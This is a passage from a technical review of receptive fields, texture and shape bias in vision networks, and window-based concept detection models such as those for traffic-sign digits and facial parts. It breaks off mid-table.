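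Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reached a similar result by covering parts of photographs. They took the images that activated a channel most strongly, placed a small random patch at about 5,000 locations in each, and recorded where it changed the activation. They did this for two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. The table shows the average widths for the scene network, and those for the object network were within 2 pixels of them.

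| Layer | Full receptive field | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| 1st pooling | 19 | 18 |
| 2nd pooling | 67 | 37 |
| 3rd convolution | 99 | 52 |
| 4th convolution | 131 | 60 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72 |

These measurements support part of the premise, because a position in a late layer depends mostly on a narrower area of the image than the recursion gives. An area 72 pixels wide still covers the 60-pixel leg from the example, but only if the position is near the middle of the leg. The weak influence of the outer pixels may also matter more to a concept model than to a typical channel, because the model can give a large weight to any channel that carries it.

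*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the effective field in ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that it grew from stage to stage by about the same factor as the grid spacing. Each position's effective field therefore seems to span roughly the same number of positions throughout the network, so a 3 × 3 window would widen the view by a similar proportion in early and late stages. The main difference between stages would then be how large the view is compared with the concept.

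### Transformer tokens can draw on the whole image

Transformers pass information between distant patches through a step called self-attention. Each layer turns the vector of every patch, called a token, into a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. Leaving out some details, it then updates token *i* as follows:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

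where *d* is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. Because an exponential is never zero, every token contributes at least a little to every other. The receptive field is the whole image after a single layer, so only measurement can reveal how local a token is in practice.

Training determines much of what one position can see. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) measured which pixels affected the central units of a vision transformer. These regions were similar in every layer before training but became broader from layer to layer afterward. However, *Growing to See* (2026) found that a model trained with the DINOv3 method, which needs no human labels, had its shortest attention distances around layer 11 rather than in its first layers.

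Some tokens lose much of their connection to their own patch. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied "rogue" tokens in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. These tokens belong to plain background patches but carry information about the whole image. Like many vision transformers, DINOv2 has an extra token, [CLS], that collects a summary of the image, and patches can read from it. In 100 photographs, the rogue tokens gave [CLS] up to 40% of their attention at layer 15, and their vectors became unusually long a few layers later.

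To test whether the reading caused the change, Ma and colleagues blocked it in every layer. The average length of the rogue vectors fell from 523 to 124, while the average for tokens on objects fell only from 57 to 51. The rogue vectors were still longer than normal, so other causes probably contribute. Blocking also improved performance on tasks that depend on local information, such as finding objects.

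A transformer trained with labels has a related problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked patches by how closely their tokens matched [CLS], and most of the top-ranked patches were background. Yet covering as many as 70% of the patches, starting from the top, did not reduce the model's accuracy. The paper concludes that information about the object had spread into background tokens. A segmentation concept model for "dog" could therefore mark a patch of grass because there is a dog elsewhere in the image, even though the concept model reads one position at a time.

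Other evidence suggests that most tokens still describe their own part of the image. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that it improves on DINOv2 by more than 6 percentage points in average IoU on ADE20k, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene. Such scores would be hard to reach if tokens did not describe what is at their location, though they could also hold information from elsewhere. *Back to the Feature* (2026) states that tokens are more local than the features of deep convolutional networks, because each begins as a small patch. However, the starting patch does not limit what attention adds later, and the measurements on background tokens contradict that claim as a general rule.

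### Where the premise holds

The premise fits early convolutional layers best, where the full receptive field is smaller than the concept. It also fits later layers when the concept is very large, such as a person who fills the picture. It is mostly wrong for a leg or an eye in the last layers of VGG16. ResNet-50's last layer has a full receptive field larger than the image, though the effective field is probably smaller. In transformers the premise is unreliable at any depth, because the amount of context varies between models and even between tokens in the same image.

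In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and trained segmentation concept models on both convolutional networks and transformers. They argue that the composite pictures need to be realistic only in small patches, since the concept model classifies each region separately. That is reasonable for early convolutional layers, but in late layers and transformers, the vector at the position of a fox pasted onto a road can also depend on the road and on the seam between them.

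Schwalbe's best segmentation scores for body parts generally came from later layers, where the view from one position usually takes in most of a leg. A texture bias in those layers would depend less on the size of the view than on which features the network has learned to extract from it.

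## Texture and shape in what networks learn

A position's receptive field can cover a whole leg, yet its vector will give a concept model little besides texture if texture is most of what the network has extracted. The case for windows is therefore strongest if single-position vectors carry mostly texture. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. From 2018, many researchers accepted that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, but newer measurements cast doubt on the size of this bias.

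### Texture, local shape, global shape and colour

Texture is a local surface pattern that remains when the larger arrangement of an image is destroyed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define it as a region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that all patches of the region have similar statistics. By this definition, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, though a single bottle is not.

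An object's global shape is its overall structure, such as its silhouette, and its local shapes are the smaller contours within it, such as a beak or a handle. An iPod and a comic book have almost the same global shape, a rectangle, but different local shapes. Colour is the hue and brightness at a point, whatever the pattern around it.

These categories overlap in practice:

| Example | Texture | Local shape | Global shape |
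|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | the repeated stripes | the edge of one stripe, or a hoof | the outline of the animal |
| Digit on a traffic sign | the flat paint | the curve of one stroke | the strokes arranged as a 3 |
| Honeycomb | the repeated cells | one hexagonal cell | the outline of the comb |

A narrow receptive field may cover only the edge of one zebra stripe, while a wider one covers enough of the pattern to include its striped texture. The stripes also bend around the body, so the texture contains some information about the animal's shape. Texture is almost useless for identifying the digit, because it is the same in a 3 and a 5.

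### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because drawings are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and look more like photographs.

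They made these images by style transfer. The algorithm adjusts a picture until its activations resemble those of, say, a cat photograph in content and those of elephant skin in style. The style part compares how strongly each pair of channels is active together,

$$G_{kl} = \sum_i a_{i,k}\, a_{i,l},$$

where $a_{i,k}$ is the value of channel *k* at position *i*. The sum runs over all positions, so shuffling the positions of the activation map leaves it unchanged. Style transfer thus treats as texture exactly the kind of information that doesn't depend on where things are.

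Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 objects and 48 textures from 16 categories into 1,280 images. They used only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked a category, with instructions that favoured neither cue. The shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts answers that match the shape and $n_t$ counts answers that match the texture.

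| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% |

This score excludes the many answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

They also showed that the preference for texture depends on the training images. They created a dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Training a ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to make it do so.

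### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network can classify photographs using only small patches. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 kernels in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 kernels, which limited the receptive field of each final position to 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. In these networks, called BagNets, a linear classifier scores each position separately, and the network averages the scores to choose the class. A BagNet therefore works much like a segmentation concept model on a layer with a very small receptive field, except that it averages the scores instead of turning them into a mask.

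Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on both datasets. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
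| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

On ordinary photographs, patches of 33 pixels are almost enough. Once the original textures are gone, a network needs a wider view.

A 33-pixel patch can contain local shape as well as texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that contributed most to each class, they found beaks for flamingos and the transition from suit to neck for grooms. For the tench, a large fish, they found fingers, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The high accuracy therefore shows that an ImageNet classifier can mostly do without the arrangement of parts, but it may still need the parts themselves and not just texture.

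Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture algorithm that keeps the channel correlations but destroys the global shape, and VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several parts of an image, separately and then together, to test whether the effects added up. In VGG16, the effects mostly added up for parts more than 30 pixels apart, whereas deeper networks combined distant parts more. The premise about texture is therefore better supported for VGG16, which Schwalbe used for some of the body-part models, than for later architectures.

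### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the cue-conflict experiment. The "texture" in its images often includes contours from the original object, and it fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

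Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

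| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The fine shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict images made this look like a texture bias. The same architecture with a modern training recipe did much better on the fine shuffle, so the weakness isn't inherent to convolutional networks.

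However, the manipulations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more from the shuffle. The shuffle also creates straight edges between pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape.

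A similar test gave nearly the opposite result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture with thousands of steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet-101 classified 84.8% of the images correctly without their shape but only 32.6% without their texture. For VGG19, the figures were 77.4% and 22.8%.

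The size of the pieces probably doesn't explain the difference, because in an image 224 pixels wide, the average cell has the area of a square about 40 pixels wide, and the pieces in the 6 × 6 grid are 37 pixels wide. It may matter more that the diffusion probably removes more texture than the bilateral filter, and that random filling can repeat the most recognisable part of an object in several cells. The claim that ImageNet networks are *not* biased towards texture therefore depends on the choice of filter and shuffle about as much as the original claim depends on style transfer.

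### Preferring, needing and encoding a cue

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate three questions: which cue wins in a conflict, which cue the network needs, and which cues its layers contain. Suppose a classifier gives each animal the score

$$3 \times \text{fur} + 2 \times \text{outline},$$

where each input is 1 if that animal's fur or outline is present and 0 otherwise. For an image with a dog's outline and a cat's fur, "dog" scores 2 and "cat" scores 3, so the classifier *prefers* texture. If someone removes the fur from a photograph of a dog, "dog" still scores 2 and "cat" scores 0. The classifier therefore doesn't *need* texture to get this image right. Even if the weight for the outline were zero, the layer would still *encode* the outline, and a different model could read it.

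A concept model learns its own weights from its own labels, so it does not inherit the classifier's reliance on fur. The premise about windows depends mostly on what a layer encodes, and experiments that put cues in conflict or suppress them do not test that directly.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias, as a ratio, does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found the cues in cue-conflict images hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they gave the correct shape label for only 4% of these images and the correct texture label for 21%.

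Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each show one cue, shape or texture, by itself. Ten classes are recognisable by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among all the network's guesses. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

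This suggests that ResNet-50 can recognise shape and texture about equally well when they appear in separate images. But the shape and texture images come from different classes, so the figure depends on which classes Kim and Lee's team picked, and harder textures would have lowered it. A value near 0.5 also doesn't show which cue the network would rely on in a photograph that contains both.

### Recovering masks from frozen features

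Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, came closer to measuring what a layer encodes. They froze ResNets trained on ImageNet and trained small read-outs to produce masks for photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with outlined objects. One kind of read-out separated objects from background, and another also labelled every pixel with its class. This resembles Net2Vec, but the read-outs used one or three layers of 3 × 3 kernels, so each output depended on a window of 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 positions. The experiment therefore does not show what a single position contains.

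The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, for one-layer read-outs on ResNet-50.

| Features | Object or background | Class at every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Stage 5, untrained network | 48.0 | 6.1 |
| Stage 5, network trained together with the read-out | 80.2 | 62.7 |

The lower scores in the first column are less impressive than they seem. If the mean covers both object and background, and the background fills three quarters of the image, a read-out that finds no objects scores (75 + 0)/2, or 37.5. The scores around 70 are well above this, so the late layers contain enough information to trace many objects, although nobody trained the network to do so.

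Islam and colleagues define shape as the silhouette and treat an accurate mask as evidence that the network encodes it. But because fur covers the dog, a read-out can produce a dog-shaped mask by marking every position that has fur, without using shape.

Their test of the read-outs on validation images with new textures addresses this problem. On these images, read-outs from the ImageNet network scored 45.7 for separating objects from background, lower than those from the untrained network scored on ordinary photographs, and 8.5 for naming the class. Read-outs from a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4 on the same two tasks.

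This is fairly strong evidence that the masks from the ImageNet network depended on texture, even though the read-outs had a window. The features may still have contained information about shape. The read-outs were trained on ordinary photographs, where texture was available, and a read-out trained on restyled images might have used other channels. Restyling can also damage the outlines.

Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of the 2,048 channels in the last stage encode shape and how many encode texture. They took pairs of images showing the same object in different textures, or different objects in the same texture, and measured how similarly each channel responded to the two. For ResNet-50 they estimated that 349 channels encode shape, 692 encode texture, and the rest belong to neither group. Training on Stylized-ImageNet changed the estimates to 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

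The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches, which cannot detect the outline of any sizeable object, still had an estimated 276 shape channels. The method uses a softmax to convert scores into shares, so every group gets a share above zero and only differences between networks are informative. A further experiment avoids this problem by ranking the channels instead of counting them. In the ImageNet network, read-outs restricted to the most texture-specific channels produced better masks than those restricted to the most shape-specific ones, while the reverse was true in the Stylized-ImageNet network.

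### Networks trained to segment or detect

A classifier can identify a dog from a patch of fur, but a network that outlines the dog or draws a box around it must locate the dog's edges. Such networks plausibly rely less on texture, and if so, concept models attached to them might too.

Geirhos and colleagues used differently trained ResNet-50s as the basis of an object detector and measured its average precision on PASCAL VOC. Training on both ordinary and restyled images, then fine-tuning on ordinary ones, raised the score from 70.7 to 75.1. They take this improvement to fit the intuition that detection benefits from shape. However, the network trained only on restyled images scored 70.6, despite its strong preference for shape. The improvement may therefore have come from the more varied training images.

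In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) studied what a segmentation network can learn from shape, texture and colour. They trained networks from scratch on images that contained only some of these cues, then tested them on ordinary images. They smoothed away the texture to leave shape and colour. To leave texture and colour, they cut patches from each class and arranged them in random cells, so that the outlines were meaningless. They used Cityscapes (real street scenes), CARLA (a driving simulator) and PASCAL Context (everyday photographs). The table shows mean IoU in percent.

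| Cues in training | Cityscapes, convolutional | Cityscapes, transformer | CARLA, convolutional | PASCAL Context, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Edge maps only | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 4.7 |

The low scores for edge maps come mostly from the difference between the training and test images. When Mütze and colleagues converted the Cityscapes test images to edge maps too, the convolutional network scored 55.8. The networks trained on texture faced a similar change, from random cells in training to real scenes in testing, so the gap between shape and texture may be exaggerated. Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither cue clearly dominates.

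Their comparison within images is more useful for concept models. On Cityscapes, the shape network correctly labelled 56.5% of pixels near boundaries and the texture network 37.2%. Inside segments the scores were closer, at 88.6% and 75.1%, and in CARLA the texture network was better than the shape network inside segments. It did best on classes that cover large areas, such as road, vegetation and buildings. A segmentation concept model could get a good set IoU for a large concept from texture alone, since few of the concept's pixels are near its boundary.

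These results concern what networks can learn from a single cue. To test which cue networks use when both are available, Heinert and colleagues took 23 trained segmentation networks and again removed texture or shape. On Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, had a mean IoU of 0.346 without shape and 0.179 without texture, but on ADE20k it had 0.105 without shape and 0.198 without texture. The same kind of network can therefore seem to favour either cue, depending on the data. They also calculate an overall shape bias, but they scale it by the average of the networks being compared, so their scores for segmentation networks and classifiers aren't comparable.

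In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested 68 networks that outline individual objects or draw boxes around them. They applied the styles of paintings to MS COCO photographs at eleven strengths and compared the networks' average precision on the restyled and original photographs. The networks kept about 18% of their original score when the whole image was restyled at full strength. They kept about 47% when only the objects were restyled, which left the contours visible against the background.

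The networks therefore used the contour, but their scores also fell a lot when the familiar texture disappeared. Part of this drop came from the style-transfer algorithm, which slightly distorts the picture. Passing the whole image through it cut the score to 58% even at zero strength. Small objects suffered most from this distortion, and Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the difference between texture and shape disappears for such objects. If so, small concepts, such as eyes or distant hands, would be poor test cases for texture reliance.

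Training images also affect the shape bias of segmentation networks. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) compared networks for near-infrared street scenes and found a noticeably higher shape bias after training on real images than on synthetic ones. This fits the strong results for texture in CARLA, a simulator that uses a small number of distinctive textures. A pedestrian detector trained on simulated streets might therefore learn features that contain more texture information than expected.

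None of these studies compares a classifier with a segmentation or detection network that has the same architecture and training images. Networks trained to outline objects use contours, but it is still unknown whether their training makes them rely less on texture than classifiers do.

### Newer transformers and vision-language models

Many current vision models use transformers and learn from captions or unlabelled images, and they generally make more use of shape. In Burgert and colleagues' test, CLIP came closest to people overall. In the test by Heinert and colleagues, one version of CLIP classified 79.9% of images correctly without texture and 75.8% without shape, so removing either cue had about the same effect, whereas ResNet-101 did far worse without texture. Using REFINED-BIAS, Kim, Lee and colleagues also found a preference for shape in every version of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP they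 tested.

Language may influence whether networks rely on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance during training shifted networks towards shape on small cue-conflict images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that the wording of the prompt could shift their answers towards texture or shape without much effect on accuracy. Neutral prompts often gave similar results to shape-oriented prompts. Since the same model can answer using either cue, its image network must pass on information about both.

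Most of these tests cannot separate local from global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) separated them by using pairs of images that show different objects but are made of the same local patches, arranged differently. A network that only counts patches, as a BagNet does, cannot tell the two images apart. DINOv2 and two models trained with language, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, were among the best at this task, while networks with similar accuracy trained only on class labels scored lower.

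A window is supposed to add information about arrangement, so in these models it may repeat what the network has already computed. However, the anagram test measures a model's response to a whole image, and this information could be in a few summary tokens instead of the token at the dog's head. Finding out would require training concept models on the individual tokens.

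## Detection: reading a window and predicting a centre

A concept model that reads a window of neighbouring vectors can use their arrangement, even if the network has not yet combined that information in any single position. Schwalbe and Schels first used a window in a small experiment on traffic signs. They reasoned that a network needs to tell digits apart to classify speed limits, so evidence that it represents digits would support the case that it is safe.

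### Finding a 3 on a speed-limit sign

The network classified 15 types of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on five types of speed-limit sign, and the concept models used the output of the network's third convolutional layer. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral dissertation, explains that fixed rules placed a box 12 pixels wide and 18 pixels high around each digit. Nobody had to outline the digits by hand because the signs follow a standard layout. The data for each digit included every image containing it and a random sample of other images, in a ratio of 7 to 3.

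The concept model is a single kernel, 3 positions wide and 4 high, that slides over the activation map and produces one score per position (in the paper's terms, it has one output filter). With *W* for the 12 places in the window, the score at position *i* is

$$p_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\delta \in W} \sum_k w_{\delta,k}\, a_{i+\delta,k} + b\Big).$$

Because the weights differ from place to place, shuffling the positions of the map would change these scores instead of only moving them.

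The score indicates whether a position is the centre of a window that contains the digit. Schwalbe and Schels found that this target generalised better than a mask. They used a window because the 3 and the 5 have the same lower half.

Few positions lie exactly at the centre of a digit, so a graded target was also tried. The target for each position is the IoU between the true box and a digit-sized box centred at that position. It is 1 at the true centre and falls off around it. For example, if both boxes cover 3 × 3 cells and one is shifted one cell sideways and one cell down, they share 4 cells and together cover 14, so the target is 4/14, or about 0.29.

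### Scores for the digit model

To calculate a set IoU, Schwalbe and Schels first had to turn the centre scores back into an area. They scaled the grid up to the size of the image, spread each score over a larger area, and added up the results where these areas overlapped. If neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart, a single correct position covers 16 of the 216 pixels in a digit box, so without spreading it would score only 0.07. When they skipped the spreading for one of their losses, the scores were similarly low, at 0.05 and 0.09.

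They compared several losses, with and without pretraining. In pretraining, the model learned to distinguish windows with the digit from windows without it, using equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy was 91%. The table gives the average set IoU over ten runs for the digit 3.

| Loss | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Binary cross-entropy, graded target | 0.421 | 0.050 |
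| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Loss from the Net2Vec code, unweighted | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| The same, weighted and with graded target | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| Set-IoU loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

Without pretraining, most of the losses failed. One likely reason is that centres are rare. On a 12 × 12 grid with one centre, a model that always predicts "no centre" is right at 143 of the 144 positions. Schwalbe and Schels instead suggest that cross-entropy and squared error take little account of distance, so a near miss is penalised as much as a prediction in the wrong corner. The set-IoU loss rewards overlap directly and worked best without pretraining, though pretraining made it somewhat worse.

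The variance between runs was below 0.004, so the standard deviation could be as high as about 0.06. The difference between 0.473 and 0.421 is therefore weak evidence that one target is better than the other, but the difference between 0.473 and 0.094 is far too large to be due to chance.

Even the best score does not prove that the model recognised the shape of a 3. On a sign for 30 km/h, a model that marked both digits perfectly would score about 0.5, because the two boxes are the same size. A model that responded to any dark stroke on a white background could score almost as high. The true area is also a rectangle of fixed size, so the digit's outline does not affect the score.

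### Was the window necessary?

Schwalbe and Schels state that covering the whole digit, or enough of it to identify it, "proved to be necessary", but they give no score for a model that reads one position and do not measure texture reliance. In the dissertation, Schwalbe adds that no single position could distinguish the 3 from the 5 and that the small network needed larger windows for "any meaningful results", but again gives no score for comparison.

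The dissertation gives the receptive field of one position in the third layer as at most 18 × 18 pixels, which means that the layer was read before its pooling step. A digit box is 12 × 18 pixels, so the receptive field of a position at the centre of a digit covers essentially the whole digit.

The argument about lower halves depends on what the model has to predict. If it has to produce a mask, it must also label a position at the foot of the digit "3". The receptive field there reaches only 9 pixels upwards, half the height of the digit, so the model cannot distinguish a 3 from a 5. If the model only has to find the centre, the correct output at the foot is "no" for both digits. The correct output at the centre is "yes", and the receptive field there can cover the whole digit.

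A single position might still be insufficient for predicting the centre if a linear model cannot extract the difference from its vector. Confirming this would require testing a one-position model with the centre as its target.

Schwalbe and Schels came close to testing this when they examined the trained weights. They could set more than half of the weights to zero without lowering the score, and sometimes the score rose. They do not report where in the window the remaining weights were. If most had belonged to one position, the window would have been largely unnecessary.

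### Two changes at once

Net2Vec reads one position and predicts a mask. The digit model changes both, reading a window and predicting a centre, so if it relied less on texture, we would not know which change was responsible.

The tables in Schwalbe's 2022 review let readers sort the published models by input and output. Besides the models already described, the review lists CHAIN, which traces how concepts in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, and a method by Zhang and colleagues that finds a separate concept vector for each image. Both produce masks, but CHAIN reads single positions, while Zhang's method reads windows. The read-outs that Islam and colleagues trained on frozen ResNets also produced masks from windows.

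| | Predicts a mask | Predicts a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one position | Network Dissection, Net2Vec, CHAIN, Schwalbe's main body-part models (2021) | no published score |
| Reads a window | the read-outs of Islam and colleagues, the method of Zhang and colleagues, Schwalbe's test of larger kernels (2021) | Schwalbe and Schels, Rabold and colleagues |

None of the methods in the review predicts a centre from a single position. The review lists two more methods that detect concepts from windows, ProtoPNet and its extension CSPP. Both learn their concepts without labels while the network is training, so they do not help to separate the effect of reading a window from the effect of predicting a centre.

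The combination would be easy to test. Schwalbe explains in the dissertation that predicting centres changes only the meaning of each output, so the concept model's architecture can stay the same. One of her proposals uses body-joint labels from MS COCO to place a smooth bump at each elbow as the target. She reports that the outputs looked promising with one such target, but gives no scores or window size.

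The missing combination matters because the target alone could affect how much a model relies on texture. For example, a strip of seven positions might cross a leg in jeans, with a channel that is 1 on denim and 0 elsewhere.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denim channel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask target | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
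| Denim summed over a window of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A model that reads one position can fit the mask labels perfectly from the denim channel alone. It cannot fit the centre labels this way because the denim channel has the same value at positions 3, 4 and 5. To find the centre, the model needs another channel, such as one that is strongest in the middle of a long, narrow outline.

But if the model reads a window of three positions, the denim activations are again enough to find the centre. Their sum over the window is highest there, and a threshold of 2.5 picks out position 4. The model now uses the width of the denim patch, which is a little information about shape, but it would also fire in the middle of a denim jacket. In this example, the centre target discourages reliance on texture and the window makes it possible again. The review's suggestion, which credits the window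 with reducing that reliance, would lead us to expect the opposite. Real activation maps have many channels, so the example only shows that this can happen.

How much a centre target differs from a mask also depends on the threshold for overlap. Rabold and colleagues counted a position as a centre if the overlap between the window and the concept's mask exceeded a threshold, set at 0.5 for noses, 0.7 for eyes and 0.8 for mouths. Suppose the window and the concept both cover 3 × 3 positions. Shifting the window one position sideways or vertically leaves an overlap of 6/9, and shifting it diagonally leaves 4/9. With a threshold of 0.5, five positions count as centres, more than half of the concept's nine. With 0.7 or 0.8, only one does. The target for noses was therefore much closer to a mask than the targets for eyes and mouths.

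### Faces with scrambled features

Rabold and colleagues used detection models for a task that texture alone cannot solve. They took photographs of faces, covered the features with a skin-like texture, and pasted eyes, noses and mouths from other photographs into the original places. Every feature was where it belonged in half of the images, while in the rest they were mixed up, so that a mouth might be where an eye should be. Both halves contain the same kinds of features, so a network cannot distinguish them by detecting only which features are present.

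They fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on 18,002 of these images, and each classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly. They then trained concept models for eyes, noses and mouths, using 500 images with masks. They left out early layers with small receptive fields because they assumed these layers contain only very local features. They intended each window to cover a whole feature, but the paper does not list the window sizes.

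The table gives the set IoU in the best layer for each concept.

| Network | Nose | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

These scores compare the predicted centres with the thresholded target, so they can't be compared with the scores of segmentation models. Rabold and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the coarse grids. The best layers were fairly early. In VGG16 they were the sixth and seventh convolutions, where each position covers a region 32 or 40 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

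The experiment has no one-position models for comparison, and the images make it easy for a model to rely on local patterns. An eye model only has to distinguish eyes from noses, mouths and smooth skin, and colour and fine detail might be enough for that.

### Rules about where the parts are

Once the concept models have located the parts, a computer can describe their arrangement in words such as "above" and "left of". Rabold and colleagues did this in four steps:

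1. They kept the largest connected area in the nose and mouth outputs and the two largest in the eye output, and took the middle of each area as the part's location.
2. They compared the locations in pairs. Part A is above part B if it is higher up and the sideways distance is at most about twice the vertical one. They defined "left of" in the same way, so a part can be both above and to the left of another.
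3. They chose 100 images, 50 from each class as predicted by the network, and favoured those where the network was least certain.
4. They passed these facts to Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming. It searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones.

For VGG16, Aleph found a single rule:

$$\text{face} \leftarrow \text{nose}(A),\ \text{mouth}(B),\ \text{above}(A, B),\ \text{above}(C, A).$$

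An image shows a proper face if it contains a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose. The third part must be an eye, because that is the only kind of part left.

The rule mentions only one eye, but it allows just one of the 12 ways to arrange two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the four places. The nose needs a part above it and the mouth below it, so it must be in the middle, with the mouth at the bottom and both eyes at the top.

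| Network | Relations in the rule | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
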